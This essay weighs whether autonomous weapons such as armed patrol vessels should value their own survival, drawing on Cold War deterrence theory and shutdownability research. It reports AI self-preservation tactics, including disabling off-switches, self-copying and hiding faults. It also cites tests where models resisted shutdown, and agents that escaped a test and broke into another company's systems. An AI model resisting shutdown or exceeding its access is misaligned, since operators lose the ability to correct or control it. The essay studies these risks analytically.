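# Should autonomous systems value their own survival? Deterrence stability and shutdownability

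## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for some time without a person approving each one. Its designers have to decide how much it should value its own survival, and two groups of writers give opposite advice. Some writers on war think that a machine afraid of its own destruction would fight less readily. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, think that a machine that values staying on has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

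Suppose two rival states on either side of a disputed strait each keep one uncrewed, armed patrol vessel there. For hours at a time, each vessel steers, tracks other ships and can open fire without human approval. Its operator, the person or body with the authority to direct it and switch it off, is ashore. One night the two vessels meet at close range, and neither can tell whether the other is about to fire. How much, if at all, should each vessel value its own survival?

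Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses "want" for any machine that acts as though it wanted something, as a chess program acts as though it wanted checkmate. Used this way, the word need not imply an inner life.

One answer is that each vessel should fear destruction. Sorin Matei, a communication scholar who writes on military affairs, argued for this in The Strategy Bridge's *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare* (2021). He worries more about obedience than rebellion, because if two evenly matched forces of very precise machines carry out every order to destroy the enemy, they will destroy each other and their makers too. He would give them "the fear of their own annihilation", along with a rule to treat other machines and people as they would want to be treated. He offers this as a thought experiment, without data. Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead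 to More Terrifying Wars?*, makes a similar point by starting from human soldiers. Fear, fatigue and stress restrain them to some degree, and a weapon that feels none of these lacks that restraint. On this view, a vessel that gave serious weight to its own loss would hold back, and if its rival did the same, they might get through the night without firing.

The other answer starts from the operator ashore. A vessel that wants to keep running has a reason to prevent its operator from switching it off. It might ignore the signal, or hide the fault that would have prompted the order. Thornley writes that a capable machine could also disable its off-switch, make threats, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power source. It would have a reason to resist even without fear, because a machine has to be on to carry out any task. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on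 this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A vessel that also valued survival for its own sake would have a further reason to resist.

### Survivability, survival weight and instrumental self-preservation

Survivability is the physical chance that a machine or force still works after an attack. A page of US defence acquisition guidance, *Survivability and Susceptibility*, defines it as the capability of a system and its crew to avoid or withstand a hostile environment and still carry out the mission. Thicker plating or a second radio raises a vessel's survivability. Survivability does not depend on what a system wants, so a moored sea mine may be very hard to destroy even though it has no preferences.

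Survival weight, written *s* in the formulas below, measures how much a machine values its continued operation as an end in itself. A vessel with *s* = 0 values staying afloat exactly as much as its mission requires. For a designer, Matei's fear of annihilation amounts to a large *s*, and whether any feeling accompanies it makes no difference to the choices that follow.

Instrumental self-preservation means staying in operation only because other goals depend on it. The roboticist Robert Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, is fairly sure that his robot vacuum cleaner has no fear of dying. When its battery runs low, it returns to its charging station without panic, because a flat battery would end the cleaning. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the example of a chess computer whose only purpose is to win, which would still have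 reason not to want anyone to turn it off mid-game. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" for such goals because it suggests a felt urge, whereas most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The difference between the two motives has a simple mathematical form. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines a machine with survival as its final goal as one that maximises

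E[ Σ γᵗ · alive(t) ],

where alive(t) equals 1 if the machine is in operation at time step t and 0 if it is not, γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and E stands for the expected value. A machine that preserves itself only as a means maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ · r(t) ],

where r(t) is the reward from its task at step t. Survival weight covers the ground between them: replace r(t) with r(t) + *s* · alive(t), and a larger *s* pulls the machine further towards survival as a goal in itself.

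Altman stresses that the two kinds of machine often look the same from outside. Both would turn away from a torpedo. Their behaviour differs once the mission no longer needs the vessel, because a vessel with *s* = 0 then gains nothing by staying on, while one with a positive *s* still does. Altman proposes to tell them apart earlier by analysing a statistical encoding of their recorded behaviour. In small simulated grid worlds, his method separated agents whose goals he had set himself, but it also wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one group of control agents, and a warship's software is very different from a grid world. For now, an observer who sees a machine protect itself can infer little about its *s*.

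### Expected utility

Expected utility is the usual way to combine a machine's goals with the risks it faces. Each possible outcome has a number, called its utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that action. The machine takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a vessel can advance into the contested channel or stay back. Advancing is worth 10 to its mission if it survives and nothing if it sinks. Staying back is safe and worth 6. The rival has threatened to fire on any vessel that advances, and the vessel estimates a 20 per cent chance of sinking if it does. The vessel adds *s* to the value of any outcome in which it is still running at the end. With *s* = 0, advancing scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and staying back scores 6, so the vessel advances. With *s* = 15, advancing scores 0.8 ×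 (10 + 15) = 20 and staying back scores 6 + 15 = 21, so it stays back.

This vessel stays back when its chance of sinking exceeds 4 / (10 + *s*). That threshold is 40 per cent at *s* = 0, 16 per cent at *s* = 15 and 10 per cent at *s* = 30. The numbers are invented, but in any choice with this structure, a smaller threat is enough to deter a machine that values its survival more.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains, and a decision-maker is deterrable if a credible threat changes its choice. The vessel with *s* = 0 is also deterrable, but it takes a bigger threat, one that endangers the mission enough. Credibility matters because the probabilities in the sum are the vessel's own beliefs, as they are in Thornley's framework, so a threat it disbelieves does not change its calculation.

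The sum leaves out the option of shooting first, which matters a great deal in a crisis. If shooting first would make the vessel safer, a high survival weight may favour the shot. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears attack. Daniel Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the probability of being attacked above which attacking first looks better than waiting.

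### Shutdown and destruction

In the sum, the vessel loses *s* whenever it stops running, whether a torpedo or its operator stopped it. Much of the dispute between the two answers comes from this. Shutdown means that the operator decides to switch the machine off, and destruction means that an enemy stops it. Either can be permanent or temporary, since an operator may scrap a vessel for good and a dockyard may repair one that the enemy has crippled. Permanence does affect how much the machine stands to lose. Fisher asks why a machine would fear being turned off if it was confident that someone would boot it up again.

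A system is shutdownable if it shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the order. This definition follows Thornley, who also wants agents to pursue their other goals competently. Without the competence requirement the problem would be trivial, since a vessel that never leaves port is easy to switch off. Some machines are shutdownable because they have no model of being shut down. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which also has no means of stopping people from shutting it down. But if an armed vessel had a model of its own situation, whether it shut down would depend partly on its preferences.

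Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on a machine causing its own shutdown order. If a machine's actions are heading for catastrophe, he sees no harm in it encouraging people to turn it off. This has some merit, since an operator would want to hear from a vessel that had begun to mistake fishing boats for warships. But honestly reporting a fault is different from contriving an emergency, and a vessel that sought its own shutdown could leave the strait unguarded, so the ban is useful here.

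Corrigibility is the wider disposition to accept correction. Thorstad lists four parts of it, which Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible machine tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off; it does not manipulate or deceive them; it tends to repair safety measures that break; and it preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. If salt water corroded a vessel's receiver for the shutdown signal, a merely shutdownable vessel could continue its patrol, since it did nothing to cause the damage, while a corrigible one would fix the receiver or report it.

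Someone must also have the authority to use the off-switch. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that such rules rarely specify who may press the button, on what evidence, or what counts as safe. The safe state is not obvious for an armed vessel in a shipping lane, where shutdown might have to begin with the weapons and end with the engines. The body that can order a shutdown may also be different from the one that can carry it out. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone. The "operator" of a vessel may likewise be a ministry, a naval command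 and a contractor.

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in a 1942 story, rank a robot's self-protection last, below obedience. The First Law forbids harm to humans, the Second requires obedience, and the Third requires a robot to protect its own existence so far as the other two allow. It is unclear whether such a ranking would hold in a real machine, and the robot in that story gets stuck between the Second Law and the Third.

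### Vessel, fleet, copy and command system

So far "the vessel" has meant one hull with one computer in it. Real systems can be built differently, and what counts as survival depends on the design. The last row below covers a command-level decision system, which is software that directs a whole force and has no hull of its own.

| What might survive | It is still in operation if | An enemy ends it by | Its operator shuts it down by |
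|---|---|---|---|
| Single vessel | the hull floats and its control software runs | sinking the hull or wrecking its computers | sending one command to that hull |
| Fleet with shared goals | enough vessels remain to do the fleet's task | sinking hulls faster than the owner replaces them | stopping every hull, or whatever coordinates them |
| Software copy | that copy is running, or can run again from storage | wrecking the computer and any backup of that copy | halting it, with deletion as a further step |
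| Command-level decision system | reports still reach it and its orders still take effect | cutting its links or destroying its data centres | stopping it at every site and revoking its authority |

Fisher treats an AI's mind as highly valuable and its body as only modestly so, because a machine can give up its body if a backup holds its mind. He suggests building an AI as a single individual with many bodies, somewhat like a colony of ants or honeybees, so that it could survive losing one. A patrol vessel built this way would be expendable, meaning that losing it would do its owner little harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin considers it an advantage that a machine can do without self-preservation altogether. Expendability also weakens threats. If *s* attaches to the stored software, a rival who threatens to sink the hull threatens little more than equipment.

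To apply *s*, we need to know what counts as the agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the agent is whatever holds a coherent set of goals, which may be one running copy of a program, every copy at once, or a group of different programs working together. If all copies of a model share their goals, the agent has no reason to avoid the end of one conversation, since the other copies carry on. If each conversation has its own goals, ending it may be a shutdown that the agent has reason to avoid. Much depends on whether a vessel's goal is for the strait to be patrolled, which an identical replacement could achieve, or to patrol the strait itself, which a replacement could not.

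They illustrate the consequence for threats with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are content so long as one of them gets her way, Anna will happily confess to everything, and only a punishment that falls on both will work. Vessels that share goals in this way would readily sacrifice one vessel for another, so a threat against any single vessel would achieve little.

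The same uncertainty affects promises. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly because some models try to avoid shutdown in tests. Arbel and colleagues point out that this reassures a machine only if the stored model shares its goals. There is a little evidence that copies matter to current models. When Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down, those that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. The wording changed two things at once, though, so it is hard to say whether the loss of the only copy or the word "never" caused the increase.

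The operator risks stopping the wrong thing. Perez warns that stopping a distributed system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which their developers had meant to keep apart during a test, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI did not learn that it had anything to shut down until four days later, when it traced the agents to itself. An operator in the strait could instead switch off one vessel and believe the matter closed while the software that sent it went on directing the rest.

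## Why Cold War strategists wanted forces that could survive an attack

The nuclear powers of the late 1950s were in much the same position as two patrol vessels that meet at night, each unsure whether the other will fire. Between 1958 and 1960, three American strategists with ties to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, worked out when armed rivals can safely wait rather than strike first. They concluded that it depends largely on whether each side's forces could survive an attack, and the theory of crisis stability grew out of their work.

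### What is left after a surprise attack

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that to deter an attack, a country has to be able to "strike back in spite of it". Many Western politicians and writers at the time believed that nuclear war had become very unlikely because each superpower could destroy the other. Wohlstetter thought this was far too optimistic, because a country's weapons deter nobody if an enemy can destroy them before they leave the ground. Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would still work after a surprise attack, rather than on how many the country owns.

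Wohlstetter took his example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Soviet attack would be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He put each bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million, even if each stood at a separate site in a shelter that would fail only if it lay inside a bomb's crater.

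Surviving an attack was only one of six requirements for retaliation. A force also had to operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters. Weapons that met one requirement well often met another poorly. Submarines were hard to find, but an enemy could jam their radio links or destroy the command centres that would send the order. Automatic retaliation would avoid this weakness. Small missiles were easy to scatter but had little room for decoys. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the city had good shelters.

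Buying more forces of every kind would not have solved the problem either. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and one Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would spend about a tenth of what the defender lost.

Wohlstetter was most critical of a plan to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. The missiles would be within range of many Soviet weapons and would get little warning of an attack, and they ran on liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in them for long. They were therefore unlikely to survive long enough to retaliate, but they would be very effective in an American surprise attack because they were so close. A Soviet planner would see them as suited mainly to striking first, and Wohlstetter thought such a force was more likely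 to provoke a war than to deter one.

If both sides were this exposed, he wrote, the situation would resemble a gun duel in a Western. Either side could escape unharmed by shooting first but would have little hope of surviving otherwise. A side whose forces are protected doesn't need to rush to strike first.

Wohlstetter accepted that protecting forces creates new dangers. Bombers on airborne alert have more accidents, and weapons spread over many sites are harder to control. He favoured measures that leave time to reconsider, such as the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a warning but turned back unless they received an order to go on. A bomber whose radio failed during a false alarm would therefore come home. If crews had instead flown on until recalled, a single crew that missed the recall could have started a war. The procedure could not work for missiles,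 since nobody could reliably call one back after launch.

### How fear compounds, and when it does not

Wohlstetter described the hurry but did not model it. Schelling did so in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which he reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and that the other suspects the same of him. It seems that a small fear could grow through such thoughts until one of them fires, even though neither wanted to. Schelling asks whether this could happen to two people who calculate what to do.

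His first answer was that it could not, at least not by degrees. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose also that each side has a known probability, P, of attacking when it should not, through madness or error. If P is 20 per cent on both sides, a mutual decision to wait is worth 0.64 to each, and attacking a side that has decided to wait is worth 0.4. Both wait, and the risk of attack from each side stays at 20 per cent. If P is 80 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Writing h for the value of a successful surprise, waiting is the better choice as long as

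P < 1 − h,

which here means below 50 per cent. Each side knows that the other can do the same sum, so the long chain of "he thinks I think" drops out. Either the basic risk is large enough to make someone attack, or nobody chooses to. One dangerous party is enough, however. If only the burglar's P is above the limit, the householder shoots in self-defence, and the burglar, who can foresee this, shoots as well.

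Fear compounds when people respond to it with nervousness. A frightened householder is a little more likely to shoot. The burglar notices, becomes more frightened, and is a little more likely to shoot too. Schelling then showed that a calm government can behave the same way if it relies on an imperfect warning system. Radar operators can mistake an attack for seagulls, or seagulls for an attack. On a fixed budget, a government can reduce missed attacks only by accepting more false alarms. As it becomes more afraid of a surprise attack, it accepts weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and adjusts its own system too.

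A simplified version, with straight lines in place of Schelling's curves, shows how far this can go. Let a be the chance that either side attacks for reasons of its own, and let each side's chance of attacking rise by k for every unit of danger it sees in the other. If p and q are the two sides' chances of attacking, then

p = a + kq and q = a + kp,

and both settle at a / (1 − k), provided that k is less than 1. With a = 2 per cent and k = 0.5, the danger rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5 per cent and levels off at 4. With k = 0.9 it levels off at 20 per cent. With k at 1 or above, it never levels off, and small fears end in war. Schelling's own condition is that the two sides' responses, multiplied together, come to less than 1.

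He also found cases in which the process weakens or reverses. If a rival becomes more alert and so harder to surprise, attacking it by mistake has worse consequences, and a government may respond by becoming slower to launch. Fear also eases when it is known that the burglar may have forgotten to load his gun. A country can even gain by protecting its rival. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, the richer of two enemies might sensibly pay to improve the poorer one's warning system.

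Forces that can survive an attack also make an accident less likely to start a war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen leads to war only if somebody believes there is no time to check what it is. A government whose forces would survive an attack has time to check, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic. Schelling therefore rejected the view that keeping armed bombers in the air must make war more likely. More of them might crash, but a country with bombers safely airborne would be under less pressure to act on a doubtful alarm. Better warning was a poor substitute for survivable forces, because a force that must launch within fifteen minutes leaves its leaders to choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of their means of retaliation.

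### Ellsberg's critical risk

How afraid does a government have to be before it attacks? Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, expressed the answer as a single number. In his scheme each government either waits or launches an all-out nuclear strike. It cannot be sure what the other will do, and it puts the probability of a strike by the other side at p. There are four possible results, each with its own value to the government that is deciding:

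- W, if both wait
- F, if it strikes first and the other side was waiting
- S, if it waits and the other side strikes
- B, if both strike

Ellsberg himself used only the first three and gave a strike the value F whatever the other side was about to do. Schelling gave the condition with all four in a footnote, and it is easier to start from there. The expected values of the two choices are

wait: (1 − p)W + pS

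strike: (1 − p)F + pB.

Waiting is better when (1 − p)(W − F) is greater than p(B − S). The first bracketed difference, W − F, is what the government loses by attacking a rival that would have stayed at peace. The second, B − S, is what it loses by waiting for a rival that attacks. The two choices are equally good when p equals

p* = (W − F) / [(W − F) + (B − S)].

This is the critical risk. The formula assumes that peace (W) is better than a successful first strike (F) and that fighting back at once (B) is better than waiting to be hit (S). If F rises above W, the government attacks even when it sees no risk of being attacked. If B falls to S, the critical risk reaches 1, and the government has no reason to strike even when it is certain that an attack is coming.

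If W = 100, F = 60, S = 0 and B = 20, the critical risk is 40 / (40 + 20), or 0.67, so the government waits unless it thinks an attack is about twice as likely as not. If the opponent then leaves its bombers in the open, a first strike becomes much more successful and F rises to 90. The critical risk falls to 10 / (10 + 20), or 0.33. The government still prefers peace to any war, but it will now attack on a suspicion that it would have ignored before.

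Ellsberg's three-value version is the special case where B equals F, which shortens the formula to (W − F) / (W − S). The same numbers then give 0.40 and 0.10. Both results are lower because a strike keeps its full advantage even against an enemy that is already attacking, but the change is in the same direction.

He himself compared submarines with the kind of European missile base that Wohlstetter had criticised, looking at both from the Soviet side. Submarines hide American weapons from a Soviet first strike, which lowers the Soviet F. Because they add little to an American first strike, the Soviet S hardly changes. With F lower and S almost the same, the Soviet critical risk rises. Exposed missiles in Europe barely lower the Soviet F, because Soviet forces could destroy them without warning. But they would do great damage if the United States struck first, so the Soviet S falls sharply,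 waiting becomes more dangerous, and the critical risk falls. The third and fourth rows below illustrate both effects with invented values.

| The opponent's forces | W | F | S | B | Critical risk, four values | Critical risk, Ellsberg's three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly protected | 100 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Left in the open | 100 | 90 | 0 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Partly protected, with exposed missiles added nearby | 100 | 58 | −40 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
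| Moved to submarines | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The European missiles also lower the American critical risk, because they make an American first strike more successful. Soviet leaders can see this, so their estimate of p may rise just as their own critical risk, p*, falls. Ellsberg thought that Schelling's reciprocal fear mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low. The missiles did make a Soviet attack slightly worse for the Soviet Union, so a planner who considered only that effect would have approved them.

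Some strategists wanted a strong first-strike capability for a different reason. Herman Kahn, also of RAND, argued that it would discourage the Soviet Union from serious provocations short of all-out war. Ellsberg disagreed with the policy, and his scheme shows that even if such a capability deters smaller provocations, it makes both governments quicker to strike in a crisis.

Ellsberg also looked at the gap in value between waiting and striking. In his three-value version, a government that sees a 10 per cent risk of attack values waiting at 90 and striking at 60. If the opponent's forces are exposed, striking is also worth 90 and the gap disappears. A lost local war or an uprising at home could then tip the decision towards striking. A wide gap also gives leaders a reason to take more care over false alarms and subordinates who might act without orders. He did not claim that anyone could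 measure these values accurately, and called the scheme "a machine for asking useful questions".

### Some strange advice

Schelling argued that the balance between two nuclear powers was stable only if neither could destroy the other's ability to strike back by attacking first. He concluded that measures against surprise attack should primarily protect weapons, and people only indirectly. He considered a weapon defensive if it could kill civilians but could not hit the other side's missiles, because it gave its owner no reason to start a war. He also thought that the US Navy had to look for ways to find Soviet submarines, in case the Soviet Union found a method first, but that Americans should perhaps hope the Navy would fail.

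More missiles could also be safer than fewer. Suppose a country can deter an attack only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive it, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A treaty that cut both sides to a small number might therefore make a first strike easier, and it would make cheating more rewarding. This meant that disarmament would not always make war less likely, though Schelling did not think it settled the case for arms races.

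### Where the idea of stability came from

Later historians have questioned whether any of this follows from deterrence itself. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) draws on research by Benjamin Wilson, who traces Schelling's idea of stability to macroeconomics. Schelling had trained in Keynesian economics, in which extra spending becomes somebody's income, that person spends part of it in turn, and the total settles down as long as each round is smaller than the last. His warning-system model works the same way, with fear in place of spending, and he called it a "multiplier" system. On Wilson's account, Schelling brought stability into deterrence theory with a technique he already knew from economics, rather than finding it in the logic of deterrence. Other strategists adopted the idea because it justified the forces they already wanted.

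An idea from economics can still be right about war, but Wilson's history draws attention to the warning-system model's assumption that each government reacts to the danger it sees at the moment without working out how its rival will react in turn. Schelling's earlier model, in which both sides do work this out, has no gradual spiral. Whether fear would build up between two autonomous vessels depends partly on which model better describes their software.

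Gavin argues that the strategists misread history. They feared a surprise like Pearl Harbor, but Japan attacked after months of American demands that it give up its conquests, and both governments understood that war was likely. They also feared a slide into war like that of July 1914, which most historians now attribute more to deliberate political choices than to mobilisation timetables. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents or military pressures alone have caused modern wars. The strategists also did not always want stability. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan any use of nuclear weapons as bargaining that would raise the risk for Soviet leaders. Gavin credits the end of that crisis more to a political settlement, in which the United States agreed to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, than to the balance of forces.

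This is good evidence against treating vulnerable weapons as the main cause of war. It is much weaker evidence against Ellsberg's arithmetic, because the value of W can reflect politics. If a diplomatic disaster lowers W from 100 to 70 in the first row of the table, the critical risk falls to 0.33, the same as when the opponent leaves its forces exposed. Ellsberg listed lost allies and setbacks at home among the changes that could make an attack more tempting.

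Gavin's essay is part of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on whether new technology has made the Cold War framework outdated. In their *Introduction* to the roundtable, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) give three reasons to think it may have. First, a country might now be able to disable nuclear forces by non-nuclear means, such as cyberattacks or precise conventional missiles, and might hope that its victim would hesitate to answer with nuclear weapons. That raises F in Ellsberg's terms. Second, the technology is spreading to more states, so a two-player model leaves out much of the danger. Third, many of the new systems shorten the time available for decisions, and psychologists have found that people under time pressure depart from careful calculation in large and systematic ways.

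Trinkunas and Lin describe how AI-assisted surveillance, together with swarms of long-range drones and very fast missiles, could make even submarines and mobile missiles somewhat less safe. The same technology might help the defender feed false data to the enemy's sensors or use better intelligence to recognise a false alarm. Trinkunas and Lin also suggest that the United States could give up its fixed land-based missiles, which an enemy can target in advance, and wait for proof that an attack had landed before retaliating. The contributors are mostly pessimistic about the short and medium term, but they differ from Schelling mainly over whether forces can still be made safe, and do not dispute that safe forces would be better.

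An incident from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis gives some support to both sides of the argument about accidents. A bear tried to get into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. The false alarm was as absurd as anything in Schelling's examples, but an officer had time to check and recognised the mistake before interceptors carrying nuclear weapons took off.

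In all of these models the values belong to governments. A submarine raises the critical risk because it is hard to find. When Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, called for forces "less in need of striking quickly to avoid its own destruction", he meant the need of leaders who might lose their weapons. Wohlstetter joked that ballistic missiles do not care which way they are told to fly. In the terms used for the patrol vessels, the missiles had a survival weight of zero. Neither Ellsberg nor the others added such a weight to his formula. They praised forces that are hard to destroy, but did not discuss forces that value their own survival.

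## Would machines that fear destruction make war less likely?

Matei proposes giving machines the caution that Cold War strategists looked for in governments. His article in The Strategy Bridge contains no model, but its argument rests on a few premises, and Ellsberg's formula is one way to test the conclusion.

### The argument

Matei first imagines a war between two equal powers, about as large as the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, with hundreds or thousands of autonomous platforms that almost never miss. The machines accept any loss that the damage to the enemy justifies. Human generals have reasoned the same way, but machines, he writes, "will never flinch". He concludes that the more precise the machines are, the more each side will lose in a war between equals.

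Matei relies partly on a formula that Frederick Lanchester devised for battles in which every unit can fire on every other. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. If both sides shoot equally well, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant. A fleet of 100 that fights a fleet of 80 to the finish therefore keeps √(100² − 80²) = 60 vessels, while two fleets of 100 destroy each other almost completely. This fits Matei's fear about equal opponents. But if both fleets shoot twice as accurately, the battle takes half as long and leaves the same number of survivors. The main problem in his scenario is that neither side ever withdraws, and precision makes losses worse only because it leaves less time to do so.

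Fear might make them withdraw. Matei does not number his premises, but his proposal depends on three:

1. A threat changes a decision only if the decision-maker has something to lose.
2. Soldiers can lose their lives, and this restrains them. War machines have nothing to lose, so using them in place of soldiers removes a restraint.
3. A machine that values its own survival has something to lose, so a survival weight restores the restraint.

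If all three hold, two states that both build fearful machines should fight less often, or at least stop sooner.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* raises a related worry using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling pointed out that a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, if the other driver sees this and can still steer. Payne compares a fully automatic weapon to the car with no wheel, because nobody can deter it, whatever its owner intends. He does not think total devastation is inevitable if two states both switch on such weapons, but he sees no obvious point at which either machine would back down.

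### Having something to lose without fear

Payne's comparison gives less support to a survival weight than it first seems to. A car without a steering wheel cannot swerve, however frightened the driver is. Similarly, a vessel with a fixed rule to fire on anything within two miles would still fire if its designers gave it a large *s*, because it never compares outcomes. A survival weight can only affect a machine that weighs consequences and is free to act on the result. Payne also imagines such a machine, which calculates the odds and decides for itself how far to escalate.

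Such a machine has something to lose even when *s* = 0. The vessel in the contested channel, whose only goal was its mission, still stayed back once its chance of sinking passed 40 per cent. The premise that machines have nothing to lose is true mainly of machines whose usefulness ends with the attack. A torpedo loses nothing by exploding, and a vessel ordered to sink one specific ship, with no task afterwards, loses almost nothing if it is destroyed in the attack.

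Fear can also drive people to violence. In Schelling's example, a frightened householder is more likely to shoot the burglar than a calm one. Replacing soldiers with machines removes some reasons to hold back and some reasons to panic, but Matei counts only the reasons to hold back.

A machine also has to foresee the loss to be deterred by it. *Deviant Machines* (2026) found nothing in the record of AI misconduct like the anticipation of punishment that classical deterrence depends on. It also warns that penalising a system in training may teach it to evade detection. If a designer tried to instil fear by penalising a simulated vessel each time it sank, the vessel might learn to avoid the situations its trainers scored instead of learning caution.

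### Whose decision has to change

During the Cold War, governments aimed their threats of retaliation at the people who could launch the missiles. With an autonomous vessel, the government decides whether to send it and with what orders, but the vessel then decides for some hours whether to fire. A threat to the government's ports or trade affects the vessel's choices only through those orders. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that the right target of a threat may be the private firm that develops a military AI system.

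This suggests making the machine count its state's losses directly, instead of making it fear destruction. Suppose that sinking a rival is worth 10 to a vessel's patrol mission but carries a 5 per cent risk of a war in which its state would lose 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so a vessel that counts the state's losses holds its fire, while one that counts only its patrol mission fires. If the second vessel can shoot from beyond its rival's range, giving it a survival weight *s* doesn't stop it, however large *s* is, because its chance of survival is the same whether or not it fires. Fear of destruction therefore makes war less likely only when the acts that risk war also endanger the machine.

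If the sum already includes the state's losses, it includes the loss of the vessel. Adding a survival weight then makes the machine value itself more highly than its owner does.

Even so, Matei's approach has some merit. A government can rarely quantify the harm a war would do, and a vessel would struggle to estimate the chance that one sinking leads to war. A survival weight is a crude substitute for political judgement, but it relies on the vessel's estimate of whether it is about to sink, which is much easier to make.

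A fearful vessel also has a drawback for its owner, which Payne's essay illustrates with a self-driving car. Jaguar Land Rover designed a concept car with cartoon-like eyes that turn towards a pedestrian who is about to cross. The car would stop in any case, but Payne thinks the eyes are useful because they make the pedestrian less sure of this. If people knew that the cars always stopped, they would walk into the road at will. A rival could exploit a vessel with a large *s* in the same way. At *s* = 30, the vessel in the channel gave way to a 10 per cent chance of sinking, so a small threat would be enough to make it leave.

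Each government would therefore like its rival's vessels to be fearful and its own to stand firm. Matei writes that fearful machines are in every combatant's interest, but he does not explain why anyone would adopt them first. There is some evidence that governments would be tempted to do the opposite. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes survey experiments that compared nuclear threats backed by automated systems with ordinary ones. The second experiment surveyed about 1,060 members of the British public. To make the test harder, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Vladimir Putin, would make the final decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a paper that shares its title with Payne's essay, summarises this research as showing that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. The public may judge threats differently from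 heads of government, but a leader who believed this result would want fearless machines.

### What each side has to know

Lonergan adopts Schelling's requirements for a successful threat. The threat must be clear and credible. It must affect how the other side weighs gains and losses, so whoever makes it has to know what the other side values. It must also come with reassurance that the other side will not be punished if it complies.

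A survival weight makes it harder to know what the other side values. An enemy can count hulls and guns, but *s* is a property of software that even its developers may not fully understand. An update could change it overnight without altering the vessel's appearance. The owner may also have reason to lie about *s*, since a state that wanted to hold the channel would claim that its vessels did not fear destruction, whether or not this was true.

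Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, shows how much deterrence depends on what the enemy knows about the weapons. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels that fire on any foreign craft within a set distance. The blockade is most stable if the vessels reliably do what their programmers intended and the enemy knows it. If they are unreliable but the enemy believes the warning that they will fire, the defender is bluffing successfully. If they are reliable but the enemy doesn't know it, the enemy has to guess what they will do. If the vessels are unreliable and the warning has also failed, neither side knows what will happen when a ship comes within that distance.

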